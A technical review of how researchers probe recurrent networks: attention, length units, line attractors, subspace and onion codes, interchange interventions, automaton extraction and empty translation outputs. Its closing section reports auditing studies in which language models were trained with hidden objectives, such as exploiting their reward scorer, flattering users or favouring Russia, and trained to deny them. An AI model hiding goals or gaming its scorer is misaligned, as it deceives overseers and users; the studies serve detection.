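For content words, though, the figures support attention better than this conclusion suggests. Nearly four in five changed under all three alterations, and 83% stayed the same when the network kept only its most-attended encoder state. The largest weight therefore usually drives the choice of a content word such as "world", though it points to an encoder state and not necessarily to the word at that position. Function words such as "of" depend more on the English words already written, so a plot of attention explains them less well.

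### A test for the length units

In the same experiment, 94% of end-of-sentence symbols survived at least one of the three changes. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to length-counting units like those that Shi and colleagues found, but did not test this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the decoder has usually just written a full stop. When all attention weights were zero, commas were the only function words to survive, and the network no longer ended its sentences in the right place. A count inside the decoder was therefore not enough in that condition, although such an abnormal input might have disrupted a working counter.

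The length units are a good case for deciding what would settle the question, because they correlate very closely with length and Shi and colleagues did not remove them. For units 109 and 334 of their English–French translator, a convincing experiment would have four parts:

1. **Separate the cues.** Use sentences without final punctuation, and pairs in which the French is much longer or shorter than the English. Otherwise the full stop could do the job, just as the short-range units do in easy agreement sentences.
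2. **Hold the words fixed.** Feed the original translation to the decoder word by word and record the probability of the end-of-sentence symbol at each position. A change to the units then can't affect the result by altering earlier words.
3. **Remove the units.** Replace their values with values from other sentences, first one unit and then both, and compare the effect with that of removing random units. Testing both together matters because one may stand in for the other. In a small image classifier, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together caused errors on more than half of the examples of one digit that the network had classified correctly without either unit alone.
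4. **Shift the count.** Measure how much each unit changes per word, then add three words' worth to its value at the start of decoding.

The last step gives the most specific predictions. If unit 109 alone determines when the decoder stops, shifting it should delay the jump in end-of-sentence probability by about three words. If units 109 and 334 contribute equally, shifting one of them should delay the jump by about a word and a half, and shifting both should delay it by three. If the units only correlate with length, the jump should stay where it was.

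Removing a unit and shifting its activation could also give conflicting results. If shifting unit 109 changes where the sentence ends but removing it has little effect, the decoder uses the unit but can also determine when to stop without it. If removing it disrupts the ending but shifting it has no systematic effect, the decoder needs the unit for something other than a count.

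## Whether information is stored in single units, directions or something else

Removing or shifting units 109 and 334 would show whether the decoder uses those two units. It would reveal little about the rest of the layer, but the whole layer predicted sentence length better than unit 109 did alone. If a network stores a count or a tense in a pattern across hundreds of units, a researcher would need to remove that pattern rather than single units.

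The usual alternative to a unit is a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across all the units. To read a direction u from the activations h, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in u and adds the results, giving u · h. If u has length 1, subtracting (u · h)u from h removes the direction's contribution. A single unit, such as unit 109, is the special case in which u is 1 at that unit and 0 everywhere else. Several directions span a subspace. Linear probes and the SVCCA ranking that Bau and colleagues used are both ways to find directions, but neither method shows how a network moves its state along a direction as it processes its input.

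### A line that adds up sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied how the whole hidden state moves. They trained plain RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated design, all without decoders, to classify reviews from three collections as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, single units looked inscrutable, but two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions.

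The analysis starts from fixed points, which are states that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives no input. If F is the update function, a fixed point h* satisfies h* ≈ F(h*, 0). The team started from states that the network visits while reading and used gradient descent to minimise

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. This turned up about 500 fixed points, and they lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve, with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. Such a curve is a line attractor. A state away from the line returns to it within a few steps, and a state on the line stays where it is until a word pushes it along. "Amazing" pushes it one way and "horrible" the other, while neutral words hardly move it.

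To find out how long a push lasts, the team replaced the network near each fixed point with its best linear approximation:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_(t-1) + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and the matrices J_rec and J_inp hold the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input. In this approximation the effects of different words simply add up. The effect of word x after k more steps is

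Σ_a λ_a^k (ℓ_a · J_inp x) r_a

Each r_a is a direction that J_rec only rescales, by a factor λ_a per step, and ℓ_a measures how much of the word's push falls along it. A push along r_a fades with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ_a|| words. If λ_a is 0.999, the time constant is about 1,000 words, and 84% of the push remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. If λ_a is 0.99, only 17% remains, and if it is 0.9, almost none does. In the trained LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the others less. The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points, which pointed the same way as the weights that produce the classification. The network therefore does something close to counting positive and negative words.

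The same arrangement appeared in nearly every combination of design and dataset, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. It also explains the computation better than a sentiment unit would, because it shows how the total builds up. If one unit carried the total, the line would run along that unit's axis.

However, the linear approximation had an error of about 10% at each step, and these errors built up, so the linearised LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. Counting positive and negative words also cannot handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that a further mechanism deals with such phrases, because the gated networks did a few percentage points better than a model that ignores word order. Their accuracy figures support this only for Yelp, where the GRU reached 95.84% and the order-blind model 93.37%. On IMDB, the order-blind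 model was more accurate than every recurrent network, so the networks trained on that dataset may have had no further mechanism.

### Splitting each state into position, word and remainder

A translator has to keep track of more than a running total. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, looked for structure in the states of encoder-decoders by writing each one as a sum of three vectors:

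h_t = μ_t + χ_x + Δh_t

The position average μ_t is the mean of the states at position t across all sentences. The word average χ_x is the mean of h − μ over every place where the network has just read word x. The remainder Δh_t is everything else, including the influence of earlier words. This split is always possible, so it is informative only if some of the pieces turn out to be negligible.

The team used a simple form of attention in which the score for decoder step s and source position t is the dot product of the two states. Writing D for the decoder and E for the encoder, the score becomes

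a_st = (μ_s^D + χ_y^D + Δh_s^D) · (μ_t^E + χ_x^E + Δh_t^E)

Multiplying this out gives nine products, each of which pairs one piece of the decoder state with one piece of the encoder state.

The easiest task was one-to-one translation, such as turning B A C into 2 1 3. In a GRU encoder-decoder with attention, the encoder's remainder was negligible, and the decoder state consisted almost entirely of its position average. The encoder's position averages were nearly at right angles to its word averages, so their dot products were close to zero. Of the nine products, only μ_s^D · μ_t^E was not negligible, and it was largest when s = t.

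A made-up example shows how this solves the task. The first two coordinates hold position and the last two hold the word, with A as (0, 0, 1, 0) and B as (0, 0, 0, 1). For the input B A, the encoder states are (3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1, 0). The decoder's first state is (3, 0, 0, 0), so only the position coordinates affect the scores, which are 9 and 0. The softmax then puts over 99.9% of the weight on the first position, and the decoder receives almost exactly (3, 0, 0, 1). The output weights for "2" point along B's word average, so the decoder outputs "2".

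The position averages come mostly from the recurrence. When Aitken and colleagues ran the trained encoder on empty input, its states followed nearly the same path, with an average difference of about 7%, so the encoder acts partly as a clock. With LSTMs, the decoder attended to the last encoder state when producing its first few words, so those networks relied more on memory and less on matching positions.

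Harder tasks needed other products:

| Task | Products that make up the attention score |
|---|---|
| One-to-one translation | Position with position |
| The same with the output reversed | Position with position, but one path runs backwards |
| Sorting letters alphabetically | Decoder remainder with encoder word average |
| Commands such as "run twice" → RUN RUN | Position with position, over 77%; all three products with the decoder's position average, over 87% |
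| English–French translation | None dominates |

Sorting has to work differently because a letter's position in the input doesn't predict its position in the output, so the decoder has to look for a particular letter wherever it is. The command task falls between these cases, since most words line up with their outputs but a few rules change the order. After "run twice", the encoder's state for "twice" resembled a second "run", so the recurrence had carried the verb forward. A comparison network with attention but no recurrence could not carry the verb forward. Instead, its state for "twice" lowered its own attention score, which returned the decoder's attention to the verb one position earlier.

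In English–French translation, the position product mattered most at the start of a sentence, before differences in word order and length had accumulated. French sentences were about 20% longer, and the position averages directed the decoder to source positions that fell gradually further behind the output position. Subtracting the position average reduced the variation among a word's encoder states by only 8% in translation, compared with 90% in the command task. The split therefore describes the simple tasks almost completely but translation only in part.

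Without attention, the parts of a hidden state that depend only on position or only on the current word explain little, even for one-to-one translation. The decoder receives only the final encoder state, so each encoder state has to carry information about all the words so far, and that information ends up in the remainder of the state. Aitken and colleagues found that the encoder's states branched like a tree, splitting at each word and ending at a separate point for each sequence. A vocabulary of three words already gives more than 14 million possible sequences of length 15. A tree of that size shows that the final state distinguishes the sequences, but not how it represents the individual words in them.

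### Nine tokens in one vector

Csordás and colleagues studied this question using a task in which a single state must hold the whole input sequence. A GRU reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and has to repeat the tokens in order. The same GRU reads and writes, so this isn't strictly an encoder-decoder, but the state after the last token is the same kind of bottleneck. During writing, the GRU receives each token it produces as its next input.

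Their first guess was that each position has its own subspace. They tested it with interchange interventions, which replace part of a state with the value it takes on another input. For example, suppose the desired output is "b d a c". The base input is "k d m c", which is wrong in positions 1 and 3, and the source input is "b p a r", which is right only there. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the trained GRU on both inputs and store the two final states.
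2. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R, so that each new coordinate is a direction across the original units.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to positions 1 and 3 in the base state with those from the source state.
4. Rotate the result back and let the GRU write its output.
5. Count a success only if the output is "b d a c" in full.

Gradient descent finds the rotation and the assignment of coordinates to positions, while the GRU's weights stay frozen. Each coordinate can belong to at most one position. The general method is called distributed alignment search.

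The second guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would help during writing, because the network could look up the token it has just written and produce its partner. Changing one token then means replacing the two pairs that contain it. The third guess, storage by magnitude, gave rise to the "onion" intervention in the last row:

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
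|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU repeats the sequence correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-token subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In networks with 1,024 units, a researcher can replace the subspace for each position without disturbing the rest. With 256 units, subspaces for pairs of tokens work far better than subspaces for single tokens. With 48 or 64 units, both linear methods fail, although the networks do the task well.

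A search can also fail because it is too weak. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues trained comparison networks that did not receive their own output as input during decoding. The pair intervention succeeded 95% of the time on the comparison networks with 64 units, so the search can find subspaces in a network this small when they exist.

### Storage by scale

The update gates suggested how GRUs of different sizes stored tokens. In a large GRU, different groups of units stopped accepting input at different times, so each group kept a different token. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so every token entered the same units, each at a smaller scale than the one before.

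A toy model with two tokens shows how this can work. Let token a be the vector (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and let the memory add the first token at full size and the second at 0.4 of its size. Csordás and colleagues use the same factor of 0.4 in a toy model of their own. The sequence "a b" gives (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.4). To read the memory, the decoder compares the two coordinates, writes the token with the larger one and subtracts that token at full size. The remainder, (0, 0.4), then gives b. Only the difference d between the two coordinates matters:

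| Sequence | Memory | d | d after subtracting the token written | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 | 0.4 | a, then a |
| a b | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | −0.4 | a, then b |
| b a | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 | 0.4 | b, then a |
| b b | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 | −0.4 | b, then b |

Suppose a researcher tries to delete the first token of "a b" by removing the direction of a. The memory becomes (0, 0.4), so d is −0.4. The decoder writes b and subtracts it, which raises d to 0.6, and then writes a. The output is "b a", with both positions wrong. The direction of a identifies the token but not its position, because the same direction holds the second token when the input is "b a".

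No other direction does better. An interchange along any direction or subspace moves d a fixed fraction f of the way from the base value to the source value. If the base is "a a" and the interchange replaces its second token with b, the output should be "a b". With "a b" as the source, the new value is 1.4 − 0.8f, which must be below 1 for the second output to be b, so f must be greater than 0.5. With "b b" as the source, the new value is 1.4 − 2.8f, which must stay above 0 for the first output to remain a, so f must be less than 0.5. No fraction satisfies both conditions.

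Adding the right amount does work. To turn the second token from a into b, add 0.4 × (b − a), or (−0.4, 0.4). This changes "a a" into "a b" and "b a" into "b b". The onion intervention does the same in a real GRU:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

E holds a learned vector for each token, s_j is the scale for position j, and g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each unit. With 64 units, this succeeded 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the team fixed γ and β at 1, so how the scale changes with position matters. The name comes from the decoder peeling off one layer at a time.

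Ordinary probes miss such a code, so a researcher who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the tokens were not stored. On the final states of the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the sequence with 1% accuracy and an MLP with 4%, while a probe that peels off tokens in order reached 97%.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks store tokens by scale because they lack room to give every token its own direction at every position. That would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper says 300), whereas storage by scale needs only 30. But the comparison networks with 64 units solved the task without storing by scale, so lack of room cannot be the whole explanation. Feedback matters too, because peeling works only if the network receives the token it has just written as input.

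The code has drawbacks that may limit it to tasks like this one. The network can retrieve tokens only in order, and each layer is smaller than the one before. At a factor of 0.4, the ninth token would be less than a thousandth the size of the first. Peeling would work badly for a translation network without attention, which needs its source words in a different order from the one it read them in.

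An intervention can succeed without describing how the network stores its information. At 1,024 units, the onion intervention succeeds 94% of the time on networks whose positions have their own subspaces, and 98% of the time on networks without feedback, which can't use an onion code. The team suspects that the intervention can imitate the real gates, because those also close in sequence.

### Maps that can match anything

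An interchange intervention applies a map to the hidden state, swaps some of the new coordinates, then undoes the map. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. A researcher could then conclude that a GRU sorts its tokens alphabetically before repeating them in the original order, even if it does not.

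The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable in the algorithm a place, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

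The argument relies on a network visiting only countably many of the uncountably many possible states. The map first gives each visited state new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the state. Any variable in the algorithm can then be computed from any one coordinate. Swapping coordinates between two inputs produces a combination that no input produces by itself, so the map can be defined to send it to a hidden state from which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. Enough such states remain for each combination to have its own. Repeating this layer by layer completes the match.

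The map in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table that already contains the answers. The theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from a limited number of examples, but experiments came uncomfortably close to showing it. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. The algorithm first determined the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interventions on untrained Pythia language models, which are transformers, matched the algorithm 100% of the time. An untrained model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

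A rotation can miss real structure, as it did in the small GRUs, while an unrestricted map finds structure everywhere. One answer is to allow only linear maps, and there is some support for this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls onion representations "patently non-linear" but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing and using a variable in non-linear form. In the largest Pythia model tested, the success of a linear map also rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, while a flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear maps.

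Another answer is to test the map on new material. The non-linear map failed on sentences with names absent from its training data, although a map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have passed. Researchers can also fit the same map to an untrained network and subtract its score, much as Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's score on random tags.

The onion result holds up fairly well against these standards. Its map is non-linear but not especially flexible. For 64 units and 30 tokens it has 2,176 adjustable numbers, only slightly more than the 2,016 in a rotation of 64 dimensions, which failed completely. The researchers derived the map's form from the gates before they fitted it, and it succeeded only 41% of the time on the 64-unit networks without feedback. This is good evidence that the small GRUs store information by scale, but the onion map has no such support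 in the large ones.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Limiting the map to linear functions does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

In one thought experiment, a language model has an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses this unit. Its value is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". The value along a separate direction is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of "the woman" adds (2, 2) to the state, which becomes (0, 1). The model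 then writes "are" instead of "is", as if the subject's gender determined the number of the verb.

*Parasite Features* reports such false features in practice with linear maps, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Recurrent networks are likely to be vulnerable too. Ravichander and colleagues found that LSTM classifiers retain information about tense that their task doesn't require, and a false feature requires only an unused direction of that kind on the input side. A simple check is to remove only the direction that separates the inputs. In the example, this means setting the extra unit to zero, which would change nothing.

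### Six units inside a population

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found a network in which a few single units matter, though the studies of line attractors and subspaces might suggest otherwise. They trained plain RNNs on random input to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between hidden states and produce visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The RNNs generate sequences, but they have no encoder and do not process language.

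Without input, the networks always settled at a single fixed point, although one would expect a fixed point for each hidden state. Linearising around fixed points therefore explained little. Random input kept the activity moving around a loop. It moved slowly through some regions, each with its own output probabilities, and quickly between them.

In a network of 150 units that imitated a two-state model, the activity's crossings from one region to the next depended on two groups of three units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons. Larger groups of units accumulated the random input and pushed the kick neurons towards their activation threshold. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network's activity in its current region, and doubling their activity made the network overshoot the next region. Cutting off the random input to the larger groups also stopped the crossings, while interfering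 with other units did not.

The loop describes how the whole population moves, and the six units explain what starts each crossing. Principal components alone would not have revealed these units, but they were needed to work out what the units do. Single units can have this role because the network's non-linear function, which sets negative values to zero, acts on each unit separately. The gates of LSTMs and GRUs also act on each unit separately, which may be why units like the number units of Lakretz and colleagues appear.

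### State-space language models

State-space models, the recurrent layers in some current language models, are the obvious next place to try these methods. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes could arise in them but did not test this. Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks. In one 2026 study described earlier, probes on a small state-space model read almost perfectly whether a running count was odd or even, so such a model can store a simple fact in a form that probes can read. The equations of state-space models give some indication of which other methods should carry over.

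Linearisation is easier in Mamba-2 because its update, h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t, is already linear in the old state. After T tokens, the original contribution of token t has been multiplied by α_(t+1) × … × α_T. A researcher can use this product to calculate how much of each token's contribution remains in a layer, without searching for fixed points or accumulating the errors that spoiled the linearised LSTM. A layer that added up sentiment over a long review would need its α to stay close to 1. The model as a whole is still not linear, because α_t depends on the current token and there are non-linear steps between layers.

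In this update, α_t multiplies every number within a block of the state by the same amount, so it cannot preserve one unit while decaying its neighbour, as an LSTM can. This gives less reason to expect single units to be special and makes subspaces a more natural place to look for stored information, although the operations that produce B_t and x_t may still favour particular units.

The layer could use either of the storage schemes that Csordás and colleagues found. B_t determines where in the state the layer writes a token, so it could write different tokens to different subspaces, or write them all in the same place at different scales. If α stays near 1 while γ_t falls from token to token, the layer reproduces the toy memory described above. If γ_t stays constant and α is 0.4, the sequence "a b" becomes 0.4a + b, with the newest token largest, which suits a task that requires the tokens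 in reverse order. Interchange interventions with both kinds of map could tell these cases apart if researchers also run them on an untrained model.

The split into position, word and remainder will probably help least, because a pure state-space model, like an encoder without attention, has to keep all its information about earlier inputs in its state. In hybrid models that also have attention layers, the nine products could still show how much of the attention depends on position.

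## What access to the inside adds to testing from the outside

Finding a subspace or an onion code requires a copy of the network, the ability to overwrite its activations and a lot of computing time. The effort is worthwhile only if it reveals something that well-chosen inputs would not. The most direct test is to try the same task with and without internal access. For recurrent networks, the closest comparisons come from classifiers that accept or reject strings of characters and have no decoder.

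### Turning a network into an automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Checking whether a string has an even number of a's takes two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A person can draw such a machine and follow every step. An automaton that always gave the same answers as a trained RNN would describe the RNN's behaviour completely.

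In the 1990s, researchers looked for automata in the hidden states. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided each unit's range into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state of an automaton. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 combinations, but 50 units give about 10¹⁵. Others clustered similar hidden states, which gave far fewer groups. Both methods fixed the groups at the start and could not correct them later. Barez and colleagues compare recent circuit tracing in large language models to these early attempts.

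Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, let the groups change during the extraction. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question:

- **Membership query.** Does the network accept this string? Anyone who can run the network can answer by looking at its output.
- **Equivalence query.** Does this proposed automaton agree with the network on every string? If not, L* needs a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

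There are infinitely many strings, so no one can answer the second question by trying them all. Weiss and colleagues used the hidden states to search for counterexamples:

1. Divide the space of hidden states into regions, very coarsely at first.
2. Feed strings to the network and the proposed automaton in parallel, and note which region and which automaton state each string reaches.
3. If the two disagree about a string, return it as a counterexample.
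4. If two strings reach the same region but different automaton states, find an ending after which the automaton accepts one and rejects the other. Run both extended strings through the network.
5. If the network disagrees with the automaton about either one, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, so split it and search again.

Suppose the network accepts strings with balanced brackets, while the proposed automaton handles one level of nesting and rejects anything deeper. After "(" and after "(()", one bracket is open, so the network's two hidden states may fall in the same region. The automaton is in different states, because it rejects every string that starts with "(()". Adding ")" distinguishes these states, since the automaton accepts "()" but rejects "(())". The network accepts both, so "(())" is a counterexample, and L* then proposes an automaton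 that handles two levels.

If "(" and "((" had shared a region instead, adding the same ending, ")", would have produced "()" and "(()". The network and the automaton both accept "()" and reject "(()", so the automaton is right about these strings and the region would need to be split.

### Errors that random testing missed

Weiss and colleagues compared this search with random testing on a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units. The networks had learned to recognise balanced brackets in strings that could also contain the letters a to z, and they classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each extraction had a 400-second time limit.

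| Network | Source of counterexamples | Automaton agrees with network on training strings | Deepest nesting it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings rarely contain nested brackets. With 28 possible symbols, the chance that four random ones spell "(())" is 1 in 614,656. On the GRU, the search through hidden states found "(())" in 1.2 seconds, while random testing took 32.6 seconds to find "(()i)ma", which has the same nesting. The search also found a string with unbalanced brackets that the GRU wrongly accepted, but random testing found no such error.

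One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Yet the search took only 1.6 seconds to find that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". In 400 seconds, random testing found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

The search found errors in the email network but did not explain it. L* ran out of time after proposing an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

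Random testing was also good enough for easier languages. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, it recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s. On small random languages, the search through hidden states relied on two aids: it split the state space into many regions at the first refinement, and it tried 100 random strings before accepting any automaton. Without these aids, the search usually stopped at about two states, and the automata agreed with the networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

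### Choosing better tests without looking inside

Random strings are a weak form of black-box testing. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept L* but used the proposed automaton to choose the tests. Their tests lead to states the automaton already has, then continue along new paths. These tests reach parts of the automaton that random strings seldom visit, and they need only the network's outputs.

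*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) gives the results for the Tomita languages. Each network had two layers of 50 units and perfect accuracy on its training and validation strings. The table shows the number of states in the final automaton for five of the seven languages.

| Strings the network should accept | Search through hidden states | Random tests | Guided tests |
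|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Never three 0s in a row | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any may be missing) | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, so extra states reflect real behaviour of the network. Guided tests showed that the network had not learned the second language perfectly. The search through hidden states missed this and stopped at five states, the number the language needs. In one run, guided testing took 1,428 tests to refute the five-state automaton, while random testing took 33,929. For the last language, the search through hidden states stopped at two states, too few even for the intended rule.

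These results reverse the advantage that Weiss and colleagues found for internal access. Muškardin trained the networks and ran the rival program, whose inventors might have got better results with other settings. The comparison still shows that good outside tests can find errors that a search of the hidden states misses. In the bracket experiment, using the hidden states worked better than random testing, but random testing is much easier to beat than good outside tests.

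In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won a competition with the same approach, although entrants received the networks and could examine their internals. For five of the eleven classifiers, they extracted automata with two to nine states. For another, they found no meaningful structure, and stopping the extraction at different points did not improve accuracy.

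Automaton extraction would be impractical for a full-size translator. With ten states and a vocabulary of 80,000 words, L* needs 800,000 queries to fill in its table for a single ending, because it must try every next word from every state. Some behaviour also can't be described by a small automaton. An automaton that copies strings of up to nine a's and b's needs a different state for each of the 1,022 possible strings, whereas a four-unit LSTM can copy them using a count and a few other numbers. In such cases, reading the hidden state gives a much shorter explanation than any automaton could.

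### Equal behaviour, different mechanisms

Defenders of internal methods point out that networks can behave alike but work differently. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat sequences. All of them do so correctly, but the large and small ones store the tokens in different ways. Their outputs on ordinary sequences do not reveal this difference, but anyone who wants to edit a stored token has to know about it.

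Knowing the mechanism can also help researchers predict errors on untested inputs. For example, a researcher who knew that the copying network's count was slightly inexact could expect outputs of the wrong length for long strings, even after seeing no such errors on short ones.

People who only use a network's output have a good reply. If two translators give the same translation of every sentence that matters to them, they lose nothing by ignoring how each one works. They can even calculate how much testing they need. Muškardin gives the number of random tests for round r of an extraction as

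m = (1/ε) × [ln(1/δ) + r ln 2]

Here ε is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement between the network and its model, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing a higher rate. For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and the first round, m is about 5,300. If the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, the chance of 5,300 random tests all passing would be less than 1%. The formula does not depend on the number of units in the network.

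But the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. On the bracket language, an automaton that had passed random tests at this standard failed after an average of 166 guided tests. The random strings contained too few nested brackets to reveal the problem. A translation company could make the guarantee much more useful by drawing its test sentences from its customers' texts, but only for as long as the customers kept sending similar texts.

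Two networks that behave the same in tests are interchangeable for a user only if the tests resemble future use. Understanding the mechanism is more valuable when the inputs may change or someone plans to modify the network.

### Why translators prefer to say nothing

Neural translation models can give a very short translation of a long sentence a good score. This is surprising because the length-counting units in LSTM translators suggest that the network keeps the probability of stopping low until it has written enough words. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examines why this happens. Shi and Knight had also worked on the study that found the counting units.

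Shi and colleagues tested their explanations on four transformers and no recurrent networks. They say the problem became somewhat less severe when the field moved from LSTMs to transformers, so it affects recurrent translators too.

When the search kept 512 partial translations instead of the usual few, the winning translation was empty (only the end-of-sentence symbol) for about half of 200 test sentences between English and German, in both directions. Between Chinese and Japanese, the figure was 1% to 3%. The training data contained no empty translations.

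Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The probability of a long translation is a product of many factors below 1, while that of an empty one has a single factor. Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes this worse. It trains the network to give the correct word a probability of 0.9, for example, instead of 1, and to spread the rest over the other words. These are the figures for German to English, using the average log probability per word to estimate the score of a 20-word translation:

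| Training | Log probability, 20-word translation | Log probability, empty translation | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | −8.0 | −8.94 | 43.0% |
| With label smoothing | −10.2 | −9.41 | 52.5% |

A log probability of −9.41 is about 1 in 12,000, which is higher than the probability of a good 20-word translation. On a plot of the stopping probability, though, it would be indistinguishable from zero, so a counter would appear to be working correctly.

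Label smoothing can't be the main cause of the empty outputs, because 43% of outputs were empty without it. Shi and colleagues also blame the empty outputs on using the same end-of-sentence symbol for sentences of every length. The probability of stopping at step t is proportional to exp(h_t · e), where h_t is the hidden vector at that step and e is the learned vector for the symbol. Because e is the same at every step, training the network to stop after 5, 12 or 30 words also raises the probability of stopping before the first word.

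They tested this in two ways. First, they removed English–German training pairs whose translation had an unusual length for its source. This should make the right stopping point more certain and leave less probability for lengths that never occur. Keeping the most frequent 75% of lengths reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20.0%, and keeping 50% reduced them to 1.0%.

They then gave each sentence length its own end symbol. For German-to-English translation, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the log probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7. They also exempted the new symbols from label smoothing, which may account for part of the drop.

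Measuring outputs was enough to discover the problem, but explaining it required knowledge of the design and several new training runs, so a customer of a translation service could not have done it. The result does not refute the account of the counting units, since those units came from LSTMs. It shows that predicting the translation requires knowing how low the stopping probability is before a unit raises it and how it compares with the score of a whole sentence, as well as when the unit raises it.

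### Searching for planted behaviour in language models

The largest comparisons of inside and outside access involve language models, all of them transformers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three found the objective, and the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. With so few teams, the result doesn't show how much access mattered compared with skill, or how much the weights mattered compared with the training data.

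Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. The search succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

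With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

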